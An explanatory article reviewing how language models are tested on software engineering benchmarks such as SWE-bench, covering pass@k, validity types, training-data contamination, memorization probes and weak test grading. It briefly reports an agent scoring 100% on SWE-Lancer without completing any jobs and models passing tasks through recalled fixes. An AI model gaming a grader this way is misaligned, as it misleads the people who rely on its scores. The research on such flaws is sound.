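# How far to trust studies of language models in software engineering: leaked benchmarks, weak comparisons and incomplete reporting

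## How are language models tested on software engineering, and what makes a test valid?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text, usually including much published source code, to produce text in response to written instructions. Software engineering includes writing code, finding and repairing faults, writing tests, and reviewing other people's changes. Many researchers have studied how well the models do this work since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The results also matter outside research. OpenAI, for instance, has used one of the test sets described below to judge how far its models can act on their own, as part of its framework for tracking catastrophic risks. A study that makes a model look stronger or weaker than it is can therefore mislead people who haven't read the study.

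### Kinds of study

Most of this research takes one of four forms. In a benchmark run, researchers give models a fixed set of tasks and score the answers by a fixed rule. RepairBench, for example, contains 574 faulty Java methods and their corrected versions. In a tool study, researchers build software around a model and measure how well the combination works. TestPilot, for example, gives a model a function's code and usage examples from its documentation, and asks it to write tests for the function. The software around the model, which supplies it with files, tools, prompts and repeated attempts, is called a scaffold or harness.

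The other two forms involve people. In an experiment, some developers work with a model and others without it, ideally by random assignment, and researchers compare their speed or quality. In an observational study, researchers watch what happens in real projects without assigning who uses a model. Khojah and colleagues followed professional engineers using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for a week and found that most of them treated its code as a guide for writing their own. This example, like RepairBench and TestPilot, comes from the survey of study types in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025). The survey classifies studies by the role the model plays, so it puts experiments and observational studies under one heading. The distinction still matters because only random assignment gives good grounds for saying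 that the model caused a difference.

Benchmark runs are the easiest to repeat with each new model, and they produce most of the percentages that model developers publish. Following a single task helps show what such a percentage means.

### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers keep shared code. Users report bugs or ask for features in "issues", and contributors answer with "pull requests", which propose specific changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each contributor's fix and kept only the pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294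 tasks.

One task concerns Astropy, a library for astronomers. A user complained that its reader for QDP files, a table format, recognised commands only in capital letters and stopped with an error on lower-case ones. The QDP program itself ignores case, and many people type such files by hand. The model receives this complaint and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It is not given the reference patch (the human-written change that the benchmark treats as correct) or the hidden tests used to grade its work. Jimenez and colleagues also removed comments made after work on the human fix began, because they might give away the solution.

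Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, found the search pattern that contained the commands and changed its upper-case letters to lower case. With that patch, Astropy would have accepted lower-case commands but rejected the upper-case ones it had accepted before. The human contributor's patch instead ignored case when matching both the commands and "NO", the marker for a missing value.

To grade the answer, a script restores the old repository, installs it, adds the new tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes after the human fix. It also has eight regression (pass-to-pass) tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check that existing features still work. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and some that had passed before. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and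 a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that tests alone could not guarantee reliable code, since the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. For example, on a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude 2 had to stop a function from crashing on true/false data. Its solution passed all the tests, but it wrote a new conversion routine when an existing function in the library could have done the conversion with one extra argument.

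In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the benchmark's tasks when given files chosen by a simple search program. Models now work as agents that open files and run code themselves. By February 2026 the best score on the benchmark's 500-task version was 80.9%.

### How the main benchmarks relate

Many studies use two older collections, HumanEval and Defects4J. HumanEval has 164 handwritten programming problems, each solvable in a few lines of code. Defects4J contains real bugs from Java projects, which researchers use to test methods of finding and repairing faults.

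SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each one for vague descriptions and unfair tests. If any of the three saw a serious problem, the task was removed. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new subset. The subset contains fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the original benchmark understated the model's ability by including tasks that no one could fairly be expected to solve.

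SWE-Bench Pro is a separate collection, despite its name. Deng, Da and colleagues built it at Scale AI from 41 other repositories in several programming languages (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They published 731 tasks, kept 858 private for later checking, and took 276 from the private code of startups. Scores for "SWE-Bench Pro" usually refer to the 731 public tasks.

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Size of the human fix |
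|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500, all from SWE-bench | one or two lines in 161 of the 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865, of which 731 public | 107.4 lines in 4.1 files on average |

OpenAI recommended Verified and then Pro, and has since withdrawn its support for both after finding serious faults in their tasks.

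### Counting repeated attempts

Chance plays a part in a model's answers, and the same prompt may produce correct code once and faulty code the next time. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The usual way of estimating it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval. The researcher collects n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

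pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the probability of at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to pick five attempts and 21 ways to pick five failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ from the observed success rate of 0.30 gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives results that are too low on average, because the observed failure rate is uncertain and, when it is raised to the fifth power, errors on the high side add more than errors on the low side take away.

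The same model scores both 0.30 and 0.92 in this example, so a comparison makes sense only at the same k. Using the larger figure also means assuming that somebody can tell which of the five attempts is the good one. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting pass@1. A small number of attempts, n, also makes the estimate noisier. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), StarCoder's developers used 200 attempts per problem for open models but 20 for models they reached through a paid interface.

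### Four kinds of validity

A measurement can be precise and repeatable but still fail to measure what it is supposed to. Baltes and colleagues note that models used to grade other work may be "reliably inaccurate", and the same can be true of benchmarks. Researchers usually divide validity into four types.

A study is internally valid if the claimed cause really produced the result. If a new repair tool beats an older one but also runs on a newer model, the improvement may come from the newer model.

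External validity is whether a result holds for other code, other models and other people. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but 15.7% of the tasks from startups' private code, so the public score would have been a poor guide to how well it would do at those startups.

A test has construct validity if its score measures the ability it is said to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of the jobs.

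Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data can support the claim. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a one-point lead is a difference of five tasks, and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks alone.

In practice, researchers classify the same problem under different types of validity. The clearest example is contamination, the exposure of a model in training to a benchmark's tasks or answers. *Byam* (2025), a study of repairing code after an update breaks it, treats contamination as a threat to construct validity. All the software releases in its data came out before the models' training cut-off, the date their training data ends. Two studies from 2024, *A Multi-Agent Approach to Fault Localization via Graph-Based Retrieval and Reflexion* and *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, list it under internal validity. In *Breaking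 the Silence*, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2023) showed that ChatGPT-3.5 could describe specific Defects4J bugs in detail, and considered this a threat to both construct and external validity. Each label is defensible. When a model remembers the answer, the study attributes its success to the wrong cause (internal validity), the score doesn't measure what it was meant to (construct validity), and the result may not carry over to new code (external validity). A reader who looks for contamination under only one of these headings may miss it.

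### Errors in both directions

Flawed tests can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. According to Zhu and colleagues, a sound benchmark must meet two conditions. A model should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the model completed the task. The first condition fails when a shortcut lets a model succeed without the ability, or when the task is impossible even for a model that has it. The second fails when the grader accepts a failed attempt or rejects a successful one. In the ten benchmarks they examined, such flaws made scores too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms.

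The main causes of inflated scores on software tasks are contamination and weak tests, which accept incorrect or incomplete code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Over-strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct code that lacks a detail the task never specified, such as the exact wording of a warning message. Poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and budget, also lowers scores. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one available in 2024.

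When a benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, the errors can cancel out in the overall score. Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, checked 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, using a language model to judge patches from ten model configurations. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The sample is small and Datacurve has an interest in the outcome, but the rates can illustrate the effect. If 260 of 1,000 patches were correct, tests with these error rates would reject about 62 of the correct patches and accept about 63 of the wrong ones. The score would be 26%, which matches the true figure, but 125 verdicts would be mistaken and about a quarter of the patches counted as successes would not work.

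The balance also shifts with the model's strength. At the same error rates, a weak model with 100 correct patches would score about 15% instead of 10%, and a strong one with 800 would score about 62% instead of 80%. The gap between them would therefore look smaller than it is.

Real error rates do not stay fixed in this way. If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct patches, no model could score above 76%, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a best score of 80.3% on the public tasks. Either the 30 tasks were an unlucky sample, or the strongest models pass over-strict tests more often than others do. They might do so by reading the surrounding code more carefully or by relying on memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost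 impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description never asked for. The model's written reasoning showed that it already knew the parameter from a later release of the software, which allowed it to pass despite the fault in the test.

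## Have the models already seen the answers?

The parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled is `edit_only`, from Django, a library for building websites. The reasoning that OpenAI published for this task, django-14725, includes a guess that Django added the parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added it in version 4.1, and the release notes are public. GPT-5.2's training data may not have included the benchmark task, but the model had an advantage that the benchmark's makers did not intend.

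Contamination therefore covers more than leaked benchmark answers, and each detection method catches some forms and misses others. Even when researchers can show that a model was trained on an answer, they still have to find out how much that raised its score.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a benchmark to leak into training data is as a verbatim copy. Programmers copy benchmarks into their own GitHub repositories, and model developers collect GitHub repositories in bulk. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, traced such a leak of QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with a one-line fault in each. Somebody's copy had ended up in the training data of StarCoder, an openly documented code model.

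Benchmarks built from real projects can leak without anyone copying them, because the current version of the project already contains the fix. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that model developers prefer recent snapshots of code so that their models don't learn outdated habits. A fix from 2019 is usually still in place years later. They found the reference patches for 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023.

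Reworded near-copies are harder to notice. MBPP, a benchmark of elementary Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full, contains a different function that does the same job under other names. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such pairs semantic duplicates. Model developers filter their training data mainly by searching for shared strings of characters or words, which misses rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters over pairs they had already identified, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the near-copies of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and 0.6% of those from MBPP.

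Models can also learn answers from indirect sources, such as release notes, later versions of the documentation, and discussions of how a problem was solved. Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent this. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which precautions fail to stop it, and conclude that a private test set stops only copies of the tasks themselves. A model can still learn from the documents on which the tasks were based. It can also see so many problems of one type that it needs little reasoning to solve a new one.

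Finally, an agent with tools may find an answer during the test, either in the test environment or online. A recent training cut-off does not prevent this, and a benchmark's publisher cannot rule it out for every user, because it depends on the conditions of each run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want researchers to isolate the test environment, read the record of what the agent did, and report both with the score. They had 41 model reports and evaluation papers checked for how they dealt with contamination, and none covered every route of contamination.

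### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to look for the benchmark in the training data, which is possible only if the developer has published that data. Zhou and colleagues compared 83 software benchmarks in Python, Java and C/C++ with StarCoder's training data. There were about 1.7 trillion pairs of texts to compare, so a program first narrowed them down. It broke each text into overlapping two-token sequences and computed a short fingerprint from them. For texts with matching fingerprints, it then calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Two people then reviewed each of the 6,643 pairs with a similarity above 0.7, and only 28% turned out to be duplicates.

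On average, 4.8% of the tasks in the Python benchmarks had leaked, compared with 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C/C++. The rate was 100% for QuixBugs, 10.6% (53 tasks) for SWE-bench Verified and 1.8% (three tasks) for HumanEval. Zhou and colleagues warn that program repair benchmarks are especially exposed, but their 12.5% average across nine such benchmarks is mostly due to QuixBugs. The other eight average about 1.5%.

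The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. Zhou and colleagues found 0.4% of Defects4J in StarCoder's data, while Wu and colleagues found the patches for 71.8% of it in The Stack v2. Differences between the two collections are unlikely to explain such a gap. Jaccard similarity falls as the amount of unshared text grows, so a ten-line fix inside a thousand-line file can never reach 0.7. A search of this kind finds copies of benchmark entries. Wu and colleagues looked for the corrected code wherever it appeared, which is a better test of whether the model could have seen the answer. A low leakage figure from a search for copies is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the answers to a benchmark based on public projects.

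Spiesberger and colleagues searched more widely, covering all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the material used to turn a general text predictor into an assistant) and a 1% sample of the much larger body of text used earlier in training. They used an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content, and then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one near-copy, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Their definition of a near-copy is broad and includes training examples that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea, so almost any large collection of Python would contain a match for a task as basic as flattening a list.

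None of these searches shows what the model did with the material. Some researchers have also compared scores on leaked and unleaked tasks. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for HumanEval and MBPP, using models of up to 16 billion parameters, which are small and weak by present standards. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that they found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between scores on the problems most similar to the training data and scores on those least similar. Zhou and colleagues report that StarCoder-7B solved the leaked problems in APPS, a collection from programming websites, 4.9 times as often as the others.

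Such gaps are hard to interpret because the most copied problems are often the classic, easy ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found this pattern on CodeForces, where problems with lower difficulty ratings were more likely to have a near-copy. Even a model that had never seen any of the problems would do better on the ones with near-copies.

### Testing a model's memory

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training data, but researchers can still ask their models for details that a task description does not give away. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models saw no code and no list of files. In a second test, the researchers gave the models the issue and a file without the functions that the reference patch had changed,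 and asked them to write the missing functions. The models had the functions' names but not their specifications. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also appeared in the human version.

The table gives the results for the model that did best on each test.

| Source of the tasks | Correct file named (o3) | Overlap with the human code (Claude 4 Opus) |
|---|---|---|
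| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 28.7% |
| Newer tasks, same repositories | 59% | 18.2% |
| Popular repositories outside SWE-bench | 55% | 13.9% |

Memorization would produce this pattern, but so could clues in the issues or the way tasks were selected for Verified. An issue sometimes names the faulty file or contains a line of code that imports it. Liang and colleagues excluded such issues, and o3 still named the right file for 70% of the remaining Verified tasks. They could not control for the selection of tasks. Verified's reviewers had removed tasks with vague descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess, which may explain some of the difference between the first two rows.

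Liang and colleagues also conclude that the models favour the 12 repositories in SWE-bench over other popular projects, but their own results give this little support. The ten models averaged about 67% on Verified, 50% on newer tasks from the same repositories, and 50% on outside repositories such as NumPy and pandas. These figures come from the paper's chart, and the ranges in its text differ somewhat. A general bias towards the 12 repositories should have raised scores on the newer tasks too. The models scored higher only on the well-known benchmark tasks, which suggests either that they had memorised those tasks or that those tasks are easier. Most of the newer tasks were created after SWE-bench, but not necessarily after the models' training data was collected.

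A third test came closer to direct proof. Liang and colleagues showed the models only the code just before each changed passage, without the issue or any mention of a bug. The share of Verified tasks in which a model reproduced at least one passage of the human fix word for word ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, because one matching passage was enough and about a third of Verified's fixes are only a line or two long. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, so it doesn't show how often such guesses succeed on tasks the models haven't seen.

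The same gap affects a newer and more striking result. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models a task's identification number and a few fragments of the issue, then revealed the rest piece by piece. Human experts checked the answers for details missing from the prompt. Every model tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks, including recall of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which an experienced Django programmer might also manage.

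OpenAI automated the questioning in February 2026. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the identification number, the description, the reference patch and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get details of the task from another model (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview), adjusting its approach based on earlier answers. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

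All three models produced details that they could hardly have worked out. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy's source code exactly, along with the four lines below it that the human fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the old and new search patterns from a Django fix. GPT-5.2 recalled the condition that another Django fix added to stop a login from querying the database when the user name or password is missing.

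OpenAI describes this last answer as the exact reference patch, but the published transcript shows a difference. The human fix checks for a missing name after Django has looked for the name under an alternative label. GPT-5.2 had clearly seen the fix, but it put the check before that step, so its version would have turned away users whose name was stored under the alternative label.

OpenAI gave examples but no rate, so its results do not show how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. OpenAI also ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, none with a complete patch. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 attached a warning about "evidence of memorization" to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote for three benchmarks.

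A model's failure to recite a fix is weaker evidence about whether it has seen the fix than a successful recitation would be. As Wu and colleagues observe, a model can retain the idea behind a fix and express it in different code, which a search for matching text would miss.

### Inferring exposure from dates and code history

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by checking whether the fix was available to the model instead of whether the model could repeat it. Their method needs only the model's written answers, the project's public history and the model's training cut-off.

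It begins by testing whether the repository was in the training data at all. The program looks for snippets that recur within the repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to predict from what comes before it. It gives the model the text up to that word and counts how often the model supplies the word. A model that has never seen the repository will sometimes guess correctly, with a probability P₀. If it succeeds k times in n attempts, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

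p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) means the same as in the pass@k formula. For Python, the method worked best with P₀ at about 0.08. With 20 prompts, a model that was only guessing would then get one or two right on average, and it would get five or more right less than 2% of the time. Five correct answers would therefore be good evidence that it had seen the repository. The actual program also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

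The program then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the training cut-off. It finds the place where the patch belongs and compares the two versions. In doubtful cases, it puts the later code into the old, faulty version and runs the benchmark's tests. If the tests pass, the later code contained an equivalent fix.

Wu and colleagues tested this on three open models whose training data they could inspect. The usual measure of such a detector is the chance that it ranks an exposed task above an unexposed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored around 0.9 across six benchmarks and wrongly flagged at most about a tenth of the unexposed tasks. Four older methods, which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to each word, scored close to 0.5.

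The first step made no difference for commercial models, because it indicated that all of them had trained on every repository in SWE-bench Verified, as expected for such popular projects. Whether a task counted as contaminated therefore depended only on whether its fix was in the code at the cut-off date. The fixes for the "clean" tasks were either written after that date or, much more often, had been rewritten or removed by then. A model could still have seen a rewritten or removed fix in an older copy of the project or in the original pull request.

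Researchers can also use dates without any code history. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems and their publication dates, so researchers can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cut-off. A fall in one model's score at its cut-off is weak evidence that it had seen the earlier problems, since the later ones may be harder. The evidence is much stronger if several models have different cut-offs and each model's score falls at its own. Harder problems are then an unlikely cause, because all the models are tested on the same problems from each month. Zhou and colleagues found none of LiveCodeBench in StarCoder's training data.

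### Why a gap in scores can mislead

Wu and colleagues applied their method to the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. The top entry, the agent TRAE running on the model Doubao-Seed, solved 394 of the 500 tasks, or 78.8%. It solved 130 of the 174 tasks they classed as clean, or 74.7%. The scores of the ten best entries fell by 5% to 12% of their original values when only the clean tasks were counted.

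They put more emphasis on the harder tasks, which would take a person one to four hours. All ten entries scored more than 20% lower on the clean tasks in this group than on the group as a whole, and they suggest that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. But the group is small. TRAE solved 19 of its 42 tasks and 9 of the 25 clean ones, so it must have solved 10 of the 17 contaminated ones. The difference between 9 in 25 and 10 in 17 could easily arise by chance. The agreement among the ten entries adds little evidence, because they all attempted the same few tasks and seven of them used closely related Claude models.

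The clean tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Code that developers later rewrote is perhaps more complicated or less well designed than code they left alone. Nobody assigned tasks to the two groups at random, so the difference in results combines the effect of exposure with the effects of any other differences between rewritten and stable code.

The same caution applies to comparisons across repositories and over time. A project that appears often in training data is usually popular, and popular projects tend to have good documentation and consistent names, which would also help someone new to the project. Newer tasks may be harder because a mature project has already had its simple bugs fixed. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. The two collections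 also differ in their projects and in how their makers chose and screened the tasks, so the gap doesn't show that nearly two thirds of the model's score on Verified came from memory.

Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of contamination has shrunk. For the best entry with each model, removing contaminated tasks lowered the score by 42.5% in 2023 and by 5.2% in 2025. They take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. That may be right, but memorised answers also add less to the score of a model that can solve four fifths of the tasks without them.

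Exposure also did not decide the outcome of individual tasks. The ten best entries all failed on 30 tasks whose fixes had been available to their models. In 16 of these, the agent looked for the bug in the wrong place, so any memory of the fix did not help. The same ten entries all solved 61 tasks that Wu and colleagues classed as clean, but in about a third of those the issue description more or less stated the solution.

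### Experiments that control exposure

To separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty, a researcher has to control which tasks the model sees. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) does this with 2,048 invented tasks. In each, the model completes a database query or a short Python function by choosing one of four values. The correct values are recorded only in a private list, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right, however capable it is.

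Singh split the tasks into halves and, for each model and type of task, trained one adapter on the answers to the first half and another on the answers to the second. Adapters are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Singh then tested every task with both adapters, only one of which had been trained on its answer. Because both results come from the same task, differences in difficulty cancel out.

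Without exposure, accuracy was about 25% in every case. With exposure, Mistral 7B gained 3.2 points on database queries and 7.2 on Python, while Gemma 4 31B gained 10.7 on database queries and 4.3 on Python. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and some remained when Singh also changed the names of tables and data fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). This is the clearest demonstration that exposure alone raises scores and that rewording a benchmark does not eliminate the effect.

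Subtracting these figures from published scores would be a mistake, however, because the size of the gain depends on how the experiment was set up. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training material, far more often than most bug fixes would, but Singh ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of their full strength, which presumably weakened the effect. The tasks also test only recall, whereas a model can often fix a real bug without having seen the solution, in which case exposure adds nothing.

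Spiesberger and colleagues used real benchmarks. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in a set from MBPP, then tested it on both halves. Without this training, the model scored 46.4%.

| Extra training material | Problems whose copies it saw | Problems it did not see | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
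| Reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that were not copies | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies helped almost exclusively with the half of the problems that the model had seen. Reworded copies helped less with those, but they also raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points. Each figure has a standard error of more than three points, so the smaller differences mean little. Filtering out exact copies would not prevent the gain on unseen problems, and a researcher who scored the model only on those problems would not detect that the gain came from leaked data.

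Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow when it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The gain from training on reworded copies of MBPP does not fit that description well. The model's score on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some of what it learned was ordinary Python.

Their most realistic experiment tested a different kind of task, reasoning about short stories. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were near-copies of any given MBPP problem. They then trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples, mixing in reworded copies of problems from MuSR, the story benchmark, at that rate. On MuSR problems whose copies the models had not seen, they scored 10 to 11 points higher than after training without any copies. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model got worse when trained without copies.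 The rate is also open to question because it comes from MBPP, one of the most elementary programming benchmarks. Olmo 3's post-training data and the sample of earlier data contained no natural copies of MuSR problems, and few benchmarks of real bug fixes are likely to have as many near-copies as MBPP.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues repeated their first experiment with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded copies barely changed the scores, and the most heavily altered ones lowered them by more than eight points. For code, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports controlled comparisons across several models, programming languages and tasks, and concludes that contamination does not inevitably inflate scores and that findings from ordinary language tasks do not always hold for code. The study does not establish the effect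 of contamination on a larger scale or in models that have gone through post-training, which include every model on today's leaderboards.

Chen and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had seen, so they disguised the benchmark. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered functions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent saw only the disguised names. A program translated its commands and passed them to the real software, and the original tests still applied.

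| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's figures are for the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of recall, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, Chen and colleagues also tested each change separately. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two points, and changing the names alone lowered them by six to seven. More than 80% of the extra steps the agents took on disguised code were for navigating it. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and it submitted the same patch both times.

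New names could make a task harder even for a model with no memory of the project, because a class that manages database queries is easier to recognise as `QuerySet` than as `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues tested for this by disguising the 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, and GPT-5.4-mini solved the same number as before. They conclude that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder.

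That check is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 tasks. On Verified, disguising the tasks had reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. A proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The model also took 8% more steps on the disguised versions, so they were at least somewhat more laborious. The drop of 6 to 14 points is probably an upper estimate of what these models gained from familiarity with the projects' names and layout. It does not capture everything they might have memorized, since a model that has memorized the idea behind a fix can still apply it when the names change.

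These estimates suggest that familiarity adds between a few points and about 15 to the SWE-bench Verified scores of models tested in 2025 and 2026. That is enough to reorder a leaderboard whose top entries are a point or two apart, but far too little to explain the rise from 2% to 80% since 2023. The newest models in these experiments are mostly small, cheap versions, so the effect for the strongest models of late 2026 is still unknown.

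### Is familiarity with a library a skill?

Some of what these tests count as contamination looks like expertise. Employers pay more for a developer with ten years' experience of Django because that person knows where things are and remembers how past problems were solved. If a model has the same knowledge, it is not obvious why a benchmark should try to exclude it. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a general version of this objection, that developers may no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar problems if the training data covers every common task.

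They accept that this may be a reasonable goal, but reply that those who hold it should say so, because a benchmark score normally implies that the model can solve problems it has not seen. Angulo and colleagues similarly argue that earlier access to material counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach a score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure.

A model can raise its SWE-bench score both by knowing how Django's features work and by knowing the particular change that closed a bug report in 2019. Knowledge of the features is useful to anyone who builds a website with Django, including a company whose own code is secret, while knowledge of the old change is useful to almost nobody, since Django's users already have that fix. But SWE-bench's Django tasks require changes to Django itself, where knowing past fixes helps most.

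GPT-5's much lower score on the startups' private code in SWE-Bench Pro is the most direct evidence that success on public projects does not fully carry over to code the model cannot have seen. But lost familiarity can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because the private tasks come from different companies and may be harder, less well documented or less thoroughly described. The disguised repositories allow a tighter comparison, because the bug and the tests stay the same, and the drop there was much smaller.

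In that experiment, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which explored the code more and ran more small trials, kept most of its score but took more than twice as many steps as on the original code. GPT-5.4-mini explored less and lost nearly twice as many points as DeepSeek-v4-Flash. A company using a model on its own software can therefore expect somewhat lower accuracy than the public score, and probably a higher bill for each task.

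## Does the grading tell correct code from incorrect code?

Most software benchmarks grade code only by running tests, so even a model that has never seen a task can pass it with faulty code or fail it with correct code. In SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the tests come from the change that originally solved the problem. The contributor wrote them to confirm their own fix and had no reason to consider how someone else might solve the problem incorrectly, or correctly in a different way.

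### Faulty code that passes

Researchers first worked on this problem with HumanEval, whose tasks are short functions. In 2023, the EvalPlus project used a language model to propose new inputs for each function, then altered those inputs to produce more. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), EvalPlus discarded inputs that the function was never meant to handle and ran the reference solution on the rest to get the right answers. The added tests exposed faulty code that HumanEval's own tests had accepted. The models of that time are out of date, but later studies still run a model's code and the human solution side by side and look for differences.

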